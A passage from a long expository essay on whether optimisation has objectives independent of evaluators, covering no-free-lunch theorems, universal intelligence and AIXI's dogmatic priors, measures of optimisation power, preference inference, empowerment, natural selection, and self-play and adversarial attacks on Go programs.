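| 0, 0, 0 | fails | fails |
| 0, 0, 1 | fails | succeeds |
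| 0, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 0, 0 | succeeds | fails |
| 1, 0, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |

Both searches succeed on six of the eight functions, and so does any other search that never tries the same candidate twice. Whichever candidate it tries first scores 1 in four of the functions, and whichever it tries second scores 1 in two of the other four. A cleverer rule for choosing the next candidate can't help, because when all the functions are equally likely, the scores already seen give no information about the rest. For the same reason, hill-climbing does no better on average than a search that always moves downhill.

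The usual objection is that real problems have patterns. Two bridges with nearly the same design usually carry nearly the same load, so testing one helps predict how much the other will carry. Treating all functions as equally likely gives almost all the weight to functions with no pattern.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, make the objection precise. When all functions in a set are equally likely, every algorithm has the same average performance on them if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. In the small case, the three functions with exactly one 1 form such a set, but the four in which *c* scores 1 do not, and a search that starts with *c* succeeds immediately on all four. Only 15 of the 255 possible sets are closed under permutation.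 With four candidates, 31 of 65,535 are, and the share keeps falling as candidates are added. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

This shows that the theorem rarely applies exactly, but it doesn't show which algorithm to use. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that problems can be unevenly distributed in many ways, each favouring a different algorithm. If we average over all possible distributions of problems instead of all functions, the original result holds again. So when designers decide what kind of problem a search algorithm is for, they always assume some distribution, usually without stating it.

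Part of that assumption is factual. Engineers can find out whether similar bridges carry similar loads, and someone designing a search algorithm who gets this wrong will build a worse one regardless of what anyone wants. The rest of the assumption is about which problems people will want to solve, so an algorithm that is excellent for bridges and useless for timetables is still good for someone who builds bridges.

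*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) tries to avoid this choice. It proposes using a distribution devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. This distribution gives more weight to functions that a short program can compute, without singling out any class of problems. Under it, some algorithms beat random search on average. If "short" had a single meaning, mathematics might determine how much each problem should count.

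### A score for all computable tasks

The most ambitious ranking of this kind covers intelligence in general. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined the intelligence of an agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, as its average performance over every task that a computer could simulate. They called a task an environment. The agent acts, the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward, and this repeats. The intelligence of an agent π is

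Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ whose rewards can never add up to more than 1.

*V*<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

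Legg and Hutter based these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives those four numbers for *k* = 1 to 4, but it continues with 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already reward a preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter also said the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, because under these weights the environments are not equally likely.

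AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, gets the highest possible score. It initially treats every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable, and updates these probabilities as it receives observations and rewards. It always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, because no program can calculate *K* in every case.

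Legg and Hutter intended their ranking to favour no culture or species, and its formula uses no human judges or scores, so it looks like what defenders of fixed objectives want. But the formula uses program length, which depends on the computer that runs the program. It therefore assumes a reference machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines.

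Suppose that on one machine a maze takes 3 bits to describe and a card game takes 6, while on another the maze takes 6 and the card game 3. One agent earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and another earns 0.1 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game. On the first machine the maze expert scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.114, and the card player scores about 0.027. On the second machine they swap scores. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

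### How to make AIXI do nothing

Eight years later, Hutter helped to show how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed reference machines that make AIXI behave almost arbitrarily badly. They used a slightly different version of the score, in which later rewards count for less and the total always lies between 0 and 1. Their main construction, which they call the dogmatic prior, works as follows:

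1. Choose any behaviour that a program could carry out, such as never doing anything.
2. Define an environment that is indistinguishable from AIXI's ordinary expectations for as long as the agent keeps to this behaviour. After the first departure from it, the reward is 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that AIXI starts out almost certain that it is in it.
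4. Let AIXI act. While it keeps to the chosen behaviour, both possibilities predict exactly the same observations, so no experience makes the threat of hell less credible.
5. Compare AIXI's options. If its ordinary expectations have a weight of ε/(1 + ε) and the threat has the rest, departing from the behaviour can be worth at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore keeps to the behaviour as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

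If ε is 0.01, AIXI assigns the threat a probability of about 99% and values any departure at less than 0.01. If it expects 0.02 from doing nothing, it will keep doing nothing, even if another action would in fact bring nearly the maximum reward.

The construction can put agents almost anywhere in the ranking. If the chosen behaviour scores very badly on the original measure, a dogmatic AIXI copies it and scores close to the minimum. If a dogmatic machine built to favour doing nothing defines the measure, doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. The same is true of any other behaviour that a program can carry out.

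An even simpler way to give an ordinary AIXI a low score is to define an environment in which the first action it would take leads to a reward of 0 for ever, and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. On a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to this environment, AIXI scores almost 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1.

Dominance needs no weights, but it can't rank agents when the class of environments contains all computable ones. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter later showed that every agent is Pareto optimal in such a class. Take any two agents that act differently at some point. Some environment leads both of them to that point, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent acts as the first one does,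 and 0 for ever otherwise. Another environment rewards the second agent's action instead. So neither agent dominates the other, however foolish one of them may seem.

This result doesn't apply to Blackwell's ranking because nothing in the wood penalises the forager for having the app. For every possible behaviour, the class of all computable environments includes one that penalises it, so a sensible agent will do worse than a foolish one in some environment.

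### Why prediction is different

Changing the reference machine harms performance much less when the task is only to predict. Solomonoff's method, from which AIXI takes its probabilities, predicts the next item in a sequence by giving more weight to continuations that short programs produce. If a program generates the sequence, the method's number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length, in bits, of the shortest such program.

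Any reference machine can simulate any other by using a translating program of fixed length. Changing machines therefore adds at most a constant to the limit on mistakes, however long the sequence is. The constant may be so large that the limit is of little use for only a hundred predictions, but a predictor on any of these machines will eventually stop making mistakes.

A predictor receives the right answer whether or not its guess was correct, so a bad starting assumption can't last forever. AIXI, however, observes only the results of the actions it takes. If it never departs from the chosen behaviour, it never gets evidence that departing wouldn't have led to hell. It does learn to predict the results of its own behaviour, but it may learn nothing about the alternatives.

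Leike and Hutter illustrate this with a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a rule that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than random guessing. The problem disappears if AIXI maximises only the next reward, because a threat about the distant future then can't affect its choices.

These results support the view that some standards of accuracy hold for nearly everyone, as Deutsch's standard of truth would. They don't show the same for standards of action, where an agent has to give up some opportunities in order to look into others.

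### Natural machines and interesting tasks

Defenders of a universal score can fairly object that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine except to make this point. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural and hope their results will help in the search for a natural one.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Legg and Hutter suggested limiting how complicated the reference machine may be. Another proposal is to accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and a standard one. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine with an ε of 0.01 needs at most about 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, depending partly on the length of the chosen behaviour's description. The rule would therefore be better at excluding elaborate dogmas than simple ones such as doing nothing.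 It also requires somebody to choose the standard machine.

Markus Müller tried to derive weights for the machines from the relations between them. He had one machine simulate another at random, with shorter translations more likely. If the process settled into stable proportions, those could serve as the weights. He found that no such stable distribution exists.

Another option is to change the agent instead of the machine. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent explores much more than AIXI. Whatever the reference machine, the gap between BayesExp's expected reward and the best it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero on average over time. This standard does not depend on the choice of machine, but an agent can also meet it by entering a trap where every action is equally bad, since no agent could do better from there. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take actions it knows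 are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, so few evaluators would want such an agent.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, suggest that if the class of all computable tasks is too broad, one could count only those of "current and future human interest". Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also suggest making the tasks of human interest more probable without excluding the rest. They define superintelligence by comparison with people and use the universal score only as formal background.

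The restriction would deal with the dogmatic prior, because no one is interested in a world that punishes every departure from doing nothing. But it would do so by selecting tasks according to human concerns, and on the evaluator-relative view such a selection has to happen somewhere. Genewein and colleagues also think the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and that the remedy may be to train a general predictor on as much data as possible from "interesting sources", but someone has to judge which sources are interesting.

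A defender of fixed objectives could instead appeal to physics and argue that the best reference machine is one on which the environments that actually occur have short descriptions. Facts about the world would then determine the weights. They would also rule out hell, since nothing suggests that acting always leads to punishment in our universe.

This is probably the best reply available, but it covers only half of an environment in Legg and Hutter's formula. Each environment specifies both what happens when the agent acts and how much reward it receives. Physics might determine what happens, but Legg and Hutter remarked that the universe does not define rewards for particular agents. They treated reward as an interpretation of the state of the world, and said that in humans this interpretation is internal, like the pain of touching something hot.

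## Whether nature has objectives that nobody chose

Natural selection produced the pain we feel when we touch something hot, and nobody chose it. Selection had been shaping living things for billions of years before there were people to want anything from the result, so it is the standard example of optimisation without an evaluator. If selection has an objective of its own, it is the example that the fixed-objective view requires.

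### What natural selection increases

An organism's fitness is roughly its expected number of offspring. If offspring resemble their parents, types with higher fitness become more common. Fitness ranks types independently of anyone's concerns. A doctor who wants to wipe out a strain of bacteria and a colleague who wants it to thrive have to assign it the same fitness.

In 1930, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which states that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. Many readers took this to mean that a population's average fitness always rises, like the score of Minsky's hill-climbing machine. George Price showed in 1972 that Fisher meant only the part of the change in fitness that comes from some genes becoming more common, with their effects on fitness held fixed. Those effects can change, because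 each organism faces different competitors when the mix of types changes.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of conflict between individual and common interests, shows how much this matters. Suppose organisms meet in random pairs and reproduce without sex. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator none.

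| Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | – | 3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 |

Defectors leave more offspring than cooperators in every mixed population, so once one defector appears, selection lowers the population's average from 3 to 1.

Fisher's theorem holds even as the average number of offspring falls. When half the population cooperates, one-third of the next generation will be cooperators. If cooperators still left 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, the average would rise from 2.25 to 2.5. The theorem predicts this rise of 0.25 (in the version for separate generations, it is the variance, 0.5625, divided by the average, 2.25). But because there are fewer cooperators, defectors now leave only 2.33 offspring and cooperators 1, so the average falls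 to 1.89. Fisher counted such losses as a deterioration of the environment.

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to say more exactly what selection maximises. His "formal Darwinism" project links the equations for changing gene frequencies to an optimisation problem facing each organism. For example, if every organism is already doing the best it can in its circumstances, selection has no change to favour. Grafen argues that these links justify treating organisms as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, which counts their effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness, as well as their own offspring.

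The prisoner's dilemma isn't a counterexample to Grafen, because a defector surrounded by defectors would only lose its one offspring by cooperating. But his claim is about individuals, and it doesn't guarantee that a population will ever reach a state in which each individual does as well as it can, given what the others do. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are fitter than people with two copies or none. Selection can't produce a population in which everyone has one copy, because on average half the children of two carriers have either two copies or none.

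Fitness is therefore a real ranking, but not obviously an objective. The types that rank highest spread, even if this leaves every organism with fewer offspring than before. One can also accept the facts about fitness without adopting it as a standard, as Ayala said of his own standard for biological progress.

### Twenty bits or none

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how strongly any process, including natural selection, steers the world. It needs a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a way of measuring how large a set of outcomes is, which can be as simple as counting them. The power in bits is then

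−log<sub>2</sub>(outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes).

A population of 20 organisms, each either a cooperator or a defector, has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Suppose selection leaves 20 defectors. If combinations with more defectors rank higher, this is the single best outcome, and selection has exerted 20 bits of optimisation power. Ranking by average number of offspring reverses the order, so every combination ranks at least as high as the actual one, and the power is zero. For someone who cares only that one particular organism defects, the power is 1 bit.

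Yudkowsky acknowledged this dependence with the example of a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position only moves disorder from the switch into waste heat, as erasing a bit does in Landauer's principle. It counts as optimisation because people care about the switch and not about the heat. If they cared equally about every physical detail, he wrote, the second law of thermodynamics would make optimisation impossible. A reader commenting on *Measuring optimization power* asked whether a different mind might see the waste photon as the goal and the switch as something hit by accident.

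Yudkowsky proposed inferring the ordering from what happens. An observer should credit a system with preferences only if this makes its future easier to predict, by more than enough to justify the extra assumption. There is no point in saying that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads. The same rule answers another commenter, who asked whether the measure makes the laws of motion infinitely intelligent, because planets always follow a path with less action (a quantity physicists calculate from energy and time) than any path he could suggest. Physicists can already predict the path from the equations, so assuming a preference for low action would not improve the prediction.

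But this test depends on the observer's abilities. Yudkowsky accepted that a powerful enough mind could predict a human brain as if it were a machine, without mentioning what the person wanted. The person would presumably still want things. His test is a sensible guide to when talking about preferences is useful, but it leaves open whether the system has any.

### Valleys, trees and bottle caps

Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) criticised definitions, among which he included Yudkowsky's, that say a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. By this standard, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle. Filan admitted that Yudkowsky could avoid this counterexample, since the cap is more simply described as a rigid object. His own liver was a harder case, because without it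 he would be dead and earning nothing, yet it seems wrong to say that it is optimising his bank balance.

Two years later, Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, offered a definition that mentions no preferences at all. An optimising system has:

- a target set, a small set of states towards which it tends to move;
- a basin of attraction, the larger set of starting states from which it does so;
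- robustness, so that it still heads for the target set after something disturbs it on the way.

A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and does so again after a push. So does a program that calculates the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. The program still arrives at 1.414 if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. Colliding billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all end up.

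The bottle cap does not make the bottle an optimising system, because the basin is no larger than the target set. Water that starts in the bottle stays there, but a molecule outside has no tendency to go back in. Flint thinks that asking whether the liver or some other part of a system does the optimising is a mistake, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The person and the economy together form an optimising system, and the liver is a part that it needs.

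Under Flint's definition, the population in the prisoner's dilemma is an optimising system whose target set is a population of defectors. Its basin is every population with at least one defector, and if someone adds a few cooperators, their descendants will die out. An observer who prefers a population of cooperators can't make that the target set by choosing it. To this extent the system determines the target, which it doesn't under Yudkowsky's measure.

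The observer still has to make some choices. Flint notes that all his examples eventually decay into a uniform gas if left in a sealed box, so he suggests specifying either a time limit or an outside source of power. The observer also has to decide what the system includes. A tree in a plot of fertile soil counts as an optimising system because it regrows after someone cuts off a branch, but if the plot also includes a persistent gardener with a saw, the target set might be a stump. According to Flint, the universe as a whole barely counts, because nearly all its possible states are already close to maximum disorder, which makes the target set almost as large as the basin. Calling a target set "small" therefore requires a way of measuring sets of states, as Yudkowsky's "share" did.

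These choices are no worse than those a physicist makes when describing any system. A more serious difficulty is that Flint's target set describes only where the system goes. He imagines adding a robot that carries the ball to the bottom of the valley whenever something blocks the ball's path. If someone flips a sign in the robot's code, it will take the ball to the highest point instead. The robot's owner would say it was broken, but by Flint's definition it is still part of an optimising system, with a different target.

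Filan later found that the definitions he had criticised can also exclude real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go well without knowing that a much stronger player, the champion Shin Jinseo, is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. His side would be more likely to win without him, so they imply that he is not trying to win. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case better, at least if the opponent is weak.

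A reply to Filan defends what it calls "goal relativism". Someone who is failing to optimise for his side's victory may be succeeding at winning by himself, or at having fun. Taken far enough, this view makes everyone a perfect optimiser of whatever they happen to do, so the reply suggests allowing only goals that are simple to state in some background language.

### One behaviour, opposite preferences

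That remedy doesn't work in general. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied what an observer could learn about a creature's preferences from its behaviour. They made the task as easy as possible by assuming the observer already knows what the creature would do in every situation.

An explanation of a creature's behaviour can have two parts. A reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the creature's rationality, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if *p*(*R*) is the behaviour the observer sees.

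Suppose a mouse at a fork always goes to the cheese and never to the trap, whichever side they are on. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for cheese | Reward for trap | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | +1 | −1 | takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | +1 | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | goes to the cheese whatever the rewards are |

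All three predict the same choice at every fork, so watching the mouse for longer can't distinguish them. The general theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. This holds because a planner can ignore its reward function, as the indifferent one does, and produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

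Anyone who wanted to help the mouse would need to know which explanation was true, because a helper who believed the anti-rational one would push it into the trap. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result of Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

The obvious response is that the anti-rational explanation is absurdly contrived. But it is hardly more complicated than the competent one. Changing "highest" to "lowest" and reversing the signs of the rewards takes very little extra code. So if simplicity means the length of the shortest program, as it did for Legg and Hutter, it doesn't separate an explanation from its mirror image. (As with Legg and Hutter's score, a rigged language could change this, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable one.)

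Choosing the simplest explanation of human behaviour may even lead to the wrong one. An explanation that treats people as indifferent needs little more than a description of their behaviour, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic explanation has to describe people's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, with supporting arguments but no proof, that explanations people would find reasonable are longer than the silly ones.

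To allow for mistakes, an observer has to assume something about which behaviour is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A critic could try to avoid them by defining "reward" as whatever a creature's behaviour tends to bring about, which would make the anti-rational mouse a misuse of words. That definition works well for a thermostat, but it implies that a chess player who blunders wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share many normative assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish, and the theorem shows that we can't have learned this from behaviour alone.

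The theorem is awkward for both sides. Defenders of fixed objectives can't infer nature's objectives from its behaviour alone, but the theorem also applies to the concerns that the evaluator-relative view relies on. Supporters of that view can reply that the theorem limits what an observer can learn from behaviour and doesn't show that the mouse has no preferences. The missing facts might be in the mouse's brain, which fits Filan's view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works.

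### Keeping options open

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005 to calculate an objective from an agent's body and surroundings, rather than infer one from its behaviour. They called this objective empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani introduce the idea in *Empowerment* (2013) by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

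Formally, empowerment is

max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is the agent's next few actions and *S* is what its sensors register afterwards. *I* is the mutual information between them, the number of bits that knowing the actions would reveal about the sensor reading. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a definite result, this reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach.

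Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent in a maze of 100 squares that can move one square in four directions or stay put. Over five steps, it ranged from 3.46 bits in the most cramped squares, from which the agent could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the best-connected ones, from which it could reach 46. An agent that maximised empowerment would head for the well-connected squares, although nobody had told it that they were good. The formula contains no goal, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes the same of its own version. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than reward.

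The results still depend on what the agent can sense. In another test, Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could push the box but not see it, every square had the same empowerment. When it could also see the box, the squares near the box had the highest empowerment, because the agent could now tell apart outcomes it could already cause. When the box was fixed in place, those squares had the lowest empowerment, because the box blocked the agent's movement. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) accordingly treats the sensor as determining which parts of the future the agent "seeks to control".

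The scores also depend on how many steps ahead the agent looks. An agent in the maze that looks one step ahead takes account only of the walls next to it. If it looks 100 steps ahead, it can reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every square scores log<sub>2</sub> 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the agent has no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that know everything and can do anything have no reason to prefer one state to another.

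Someone must also choose whose knowledge to use when measuring empowerment. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which is based on how the world really works, from subjective empowerment, which is based on what the agent believes. A prisoner in an unlocked cell who believes the door is locked has high objective empowerment but low subjective empowerment.

An animal's sensors and muscles evolved by natural selection, so empowerment comes closer than most candidates to an objective that nobody chose. Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution may have produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, since having options is a rough proxy for future survival. They say the work so far doesn't establish this. Even if it were true, empowerment would be valuable to the animal as a means to something else.

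An engineer who gives a robot this objective has decided that options are worth having for their own sake. That is often a reasonable default, because most goals are easier to reach from a well-connected square than from a dead end. But the robot won't go into the dead end even if what its owner wants is there. People buy corkscrews to drink wine, even though opening a bottle uses up an option that the corkscrew provided. In some shared environments, one agent can also raise its empowerment only by lowering another's.

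### When a direction of change is an objective

A system has an objective only if it can fail to reach it. This requires some part of the system to register how close the system is to the target and guide what it does next. Hot tea cools and defectors replace cooperators, but neither process can go wrong. Similarly, a ball that comes to rest against a stone halfway down the side of a valley hasn't failed at anything.

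One way to look for an objective in a system is to try to fool it. If someone holds a lit match under a thermostat, it will turn off the heating in a cold room. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley can't be fooled in this way. Bacteria can. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food but that resemble sugars it can use, so something in the bacterium represents food and can do so wrongly.

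Natural selection seems to be like the ball, with a direction but no objective. Whatever leaves more descendants becomes more common, and the process contains no internal measure of fitness that could be falsified. It has nonetheless produced countless organisms that do have objectives. Nobody chose the bacterium's criterion, but it still belongs to an evaluator, in the weak sense that a thermostat is one. The evaluator-relative view is compatible with objectives of this kind. It implies only that more sugar was no better than less before anything sought it.

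The test has a weakness. Someone could say that the bacterium in Adler's experiment wasn't fooled, because its objective was to stimulate its receptors and it succeeded. Philosophers such as Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan would reply that bacteria have these receptors because the receptors led their ancestors to food, so the receptors are for finding food. This gives defenders of fixed objectives a good account of Geach's eyes and stomachs. An eye with a cataract fails to do what eyes were selected for, whether or not anybody minds.

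But evolutionary history supplies conflicting standards, sometimes within one animal. Some mice carry a set of genes called the *t* haplotype, which cripples the sperm that don't carry it. A male with one copy passes it to most of his offspring instead of half, which is why it has persisted. Mice with two copies often die before birth or, if male, are sterile. Selection preserved these genes because they cripple sperm, just as it preserved eyes because they see. A change that made the genes better at crippling sperm would be an improvement by that standard but would leave the mice worse off, and their evolutionary history doesn't determine which standard should prevail.

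To show that selection itself had an objective, biologists would need to find populations that counteracted departures from it. If the objective were high average fitness, a population whose average fell from 3 offspring towards 1 would start to produce more cooperators than inheritance predicts, and researchers could trigger the same response by faking whatever signal indicated the fall. Worker honeybees do something a little like this when they eat eggs laid by other workers. But selection favoured that habit as it favours any other trait, so the objective belongs to the bees or their colony rather than to selection.

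## Training machines without human examples

Designers decide what counts as success for every machine-learning system, whereas nobody set a goal for natural selection. Some designers now leave out the human examples that earlier systems learned from, because good examples are expensive and a program that only copies people is unlikely to surpass them.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) calls a model self-improving if its training runs without continuing human supervision, even if it relies on outside verifiers. But a language model has usually learned from a vast amount of human writing before this training begins. The table compares the main methods across the three roles of a human benchmark.

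| Method | Source of the goal | Human examples or judgements | Comparison for scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in games | rules that people wrote | none | earlier programs, human players |
| Checkable rewards | people who choose the questions and the check | questions with answers | tests that people wrote |
| Self-set coding tasks | people who decide what makes a good task | none after the first stage of training | tests that people wrote |
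| Majority vote or confidence | people who choose the questions and reward agreement | questions without answers | tests that people wrote |
| Measurements of the world | whoever picks the measurement | optional | the measurement itself |
| Open-ended search | whoever picks the observer | varies | what the observer can predict |

### Learning Go from the rules

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. According to Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input*, it had first studied millions of moves by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with only the rules and random moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes how it became its own teacher:

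1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

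After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human examples. Its goal still came from people, who invented the game and its rules for deciding who wins. It was compared with another program, but the result impressed people largely because that program had beaten a human champion.

### Stronger against whom

Self-play tests whether a new version of a program beats the old one. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that beating the old version may not be progress. Suppose a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Training switches it to paper, then to scissors, then to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the program ends up playing rock again.

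Balduzzi and colleagues study games in which two players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss. They call a game transitive if every player *v* can have a rating *f*(*v*) such that its expected result against *w* is *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). Getting better against one opponent then means getting better against all of them. In a cyclic game, each player's wins and losses cancel out over all opponents. They proved that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

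For example, suppose program A beats program B by 6 points on average, B beats C by 6, and C beats A by 3. If each program's rating is its average result against all three programs, counting 0 against itself, then A is rated 1, B 0 and C −1, so A has the highest rating even though it loses to C. Subtracting the difference between two programs' ratings from the result between them leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 5 points each.

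If we add a second copy of C to the tournament, the averages become 0 for A, 1.5 for B and −0.75 for C. B is now first although none of the programs has changed, so "stronger" has no fixed meaning here until someone specifies the opponents.

Balduzzi and colleagues replace the best agent with a mixture. Someone who chooses A two-fifths of the time, B one-fifth and C two-fifths will break even against all three programs. The extra copy of C doesn't change this, because the two copies share C's two-fifths.

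### The best possible opponent

A mixture like this is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, it gives a fixed measure of strength. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against the best possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. In a fair game, this is its average loss to that opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exploitability because a program can score well against a fixed set of opponents by exploiting their flaws and still be easy for others to beat.

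In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the figures are:

| Rock, paper, scissors | Best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | paper | 1 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | paper | 0.25 |
| one-third each | anything | 0 |

In the middle row, paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it gains 0.25 a round. This ranking doesn't depend on who enters the tournament and needs no human examples, judges or scores, so it is one of the better cases for fixed objectives.

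But it ranks strategies by their worst result, and a player may care about something else. Against a child who always plays rock, the strategy in the bottom row only breaks even, while always playing paper wins every round, even though its exploitability is 1. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) gives an example from Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board. In one position, a player can take a gamble that wins immediately at least half the time and otherwise leaves them well behind. The gamble is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but playing a slow endgame is safer against a much weaker one.

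The measure also loses its guarantee outside two-player zero-sum games. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both drivers keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another. A driver who follows the first will crash into one who follows the second.

No one can calculate exploitability exactly in a large game, so researchers usually estimate it by training a new program to beat a frozen copy of the one being tested. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The challengers won about 1.0 unit a round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. This is good evidence that Solly improved, but a better challenger might have won more.

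### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

Go shows how far such a measure can differ from a rating. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns mainly from self-play and is much stronger than any human in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat it. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). Amateurs easily beat these opponents but lose to KataGo, so the results form a cycle.

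One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without computer help. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other programs with the same weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first trained KataGo on positions from the attack. KataGo then never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of its games. The second defence alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the final defender, still beat it in 81% of games. The third used a different type of neural network, but the weakness remained. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that only meets opponents that play as it does may never lose because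 of a mistake they share.

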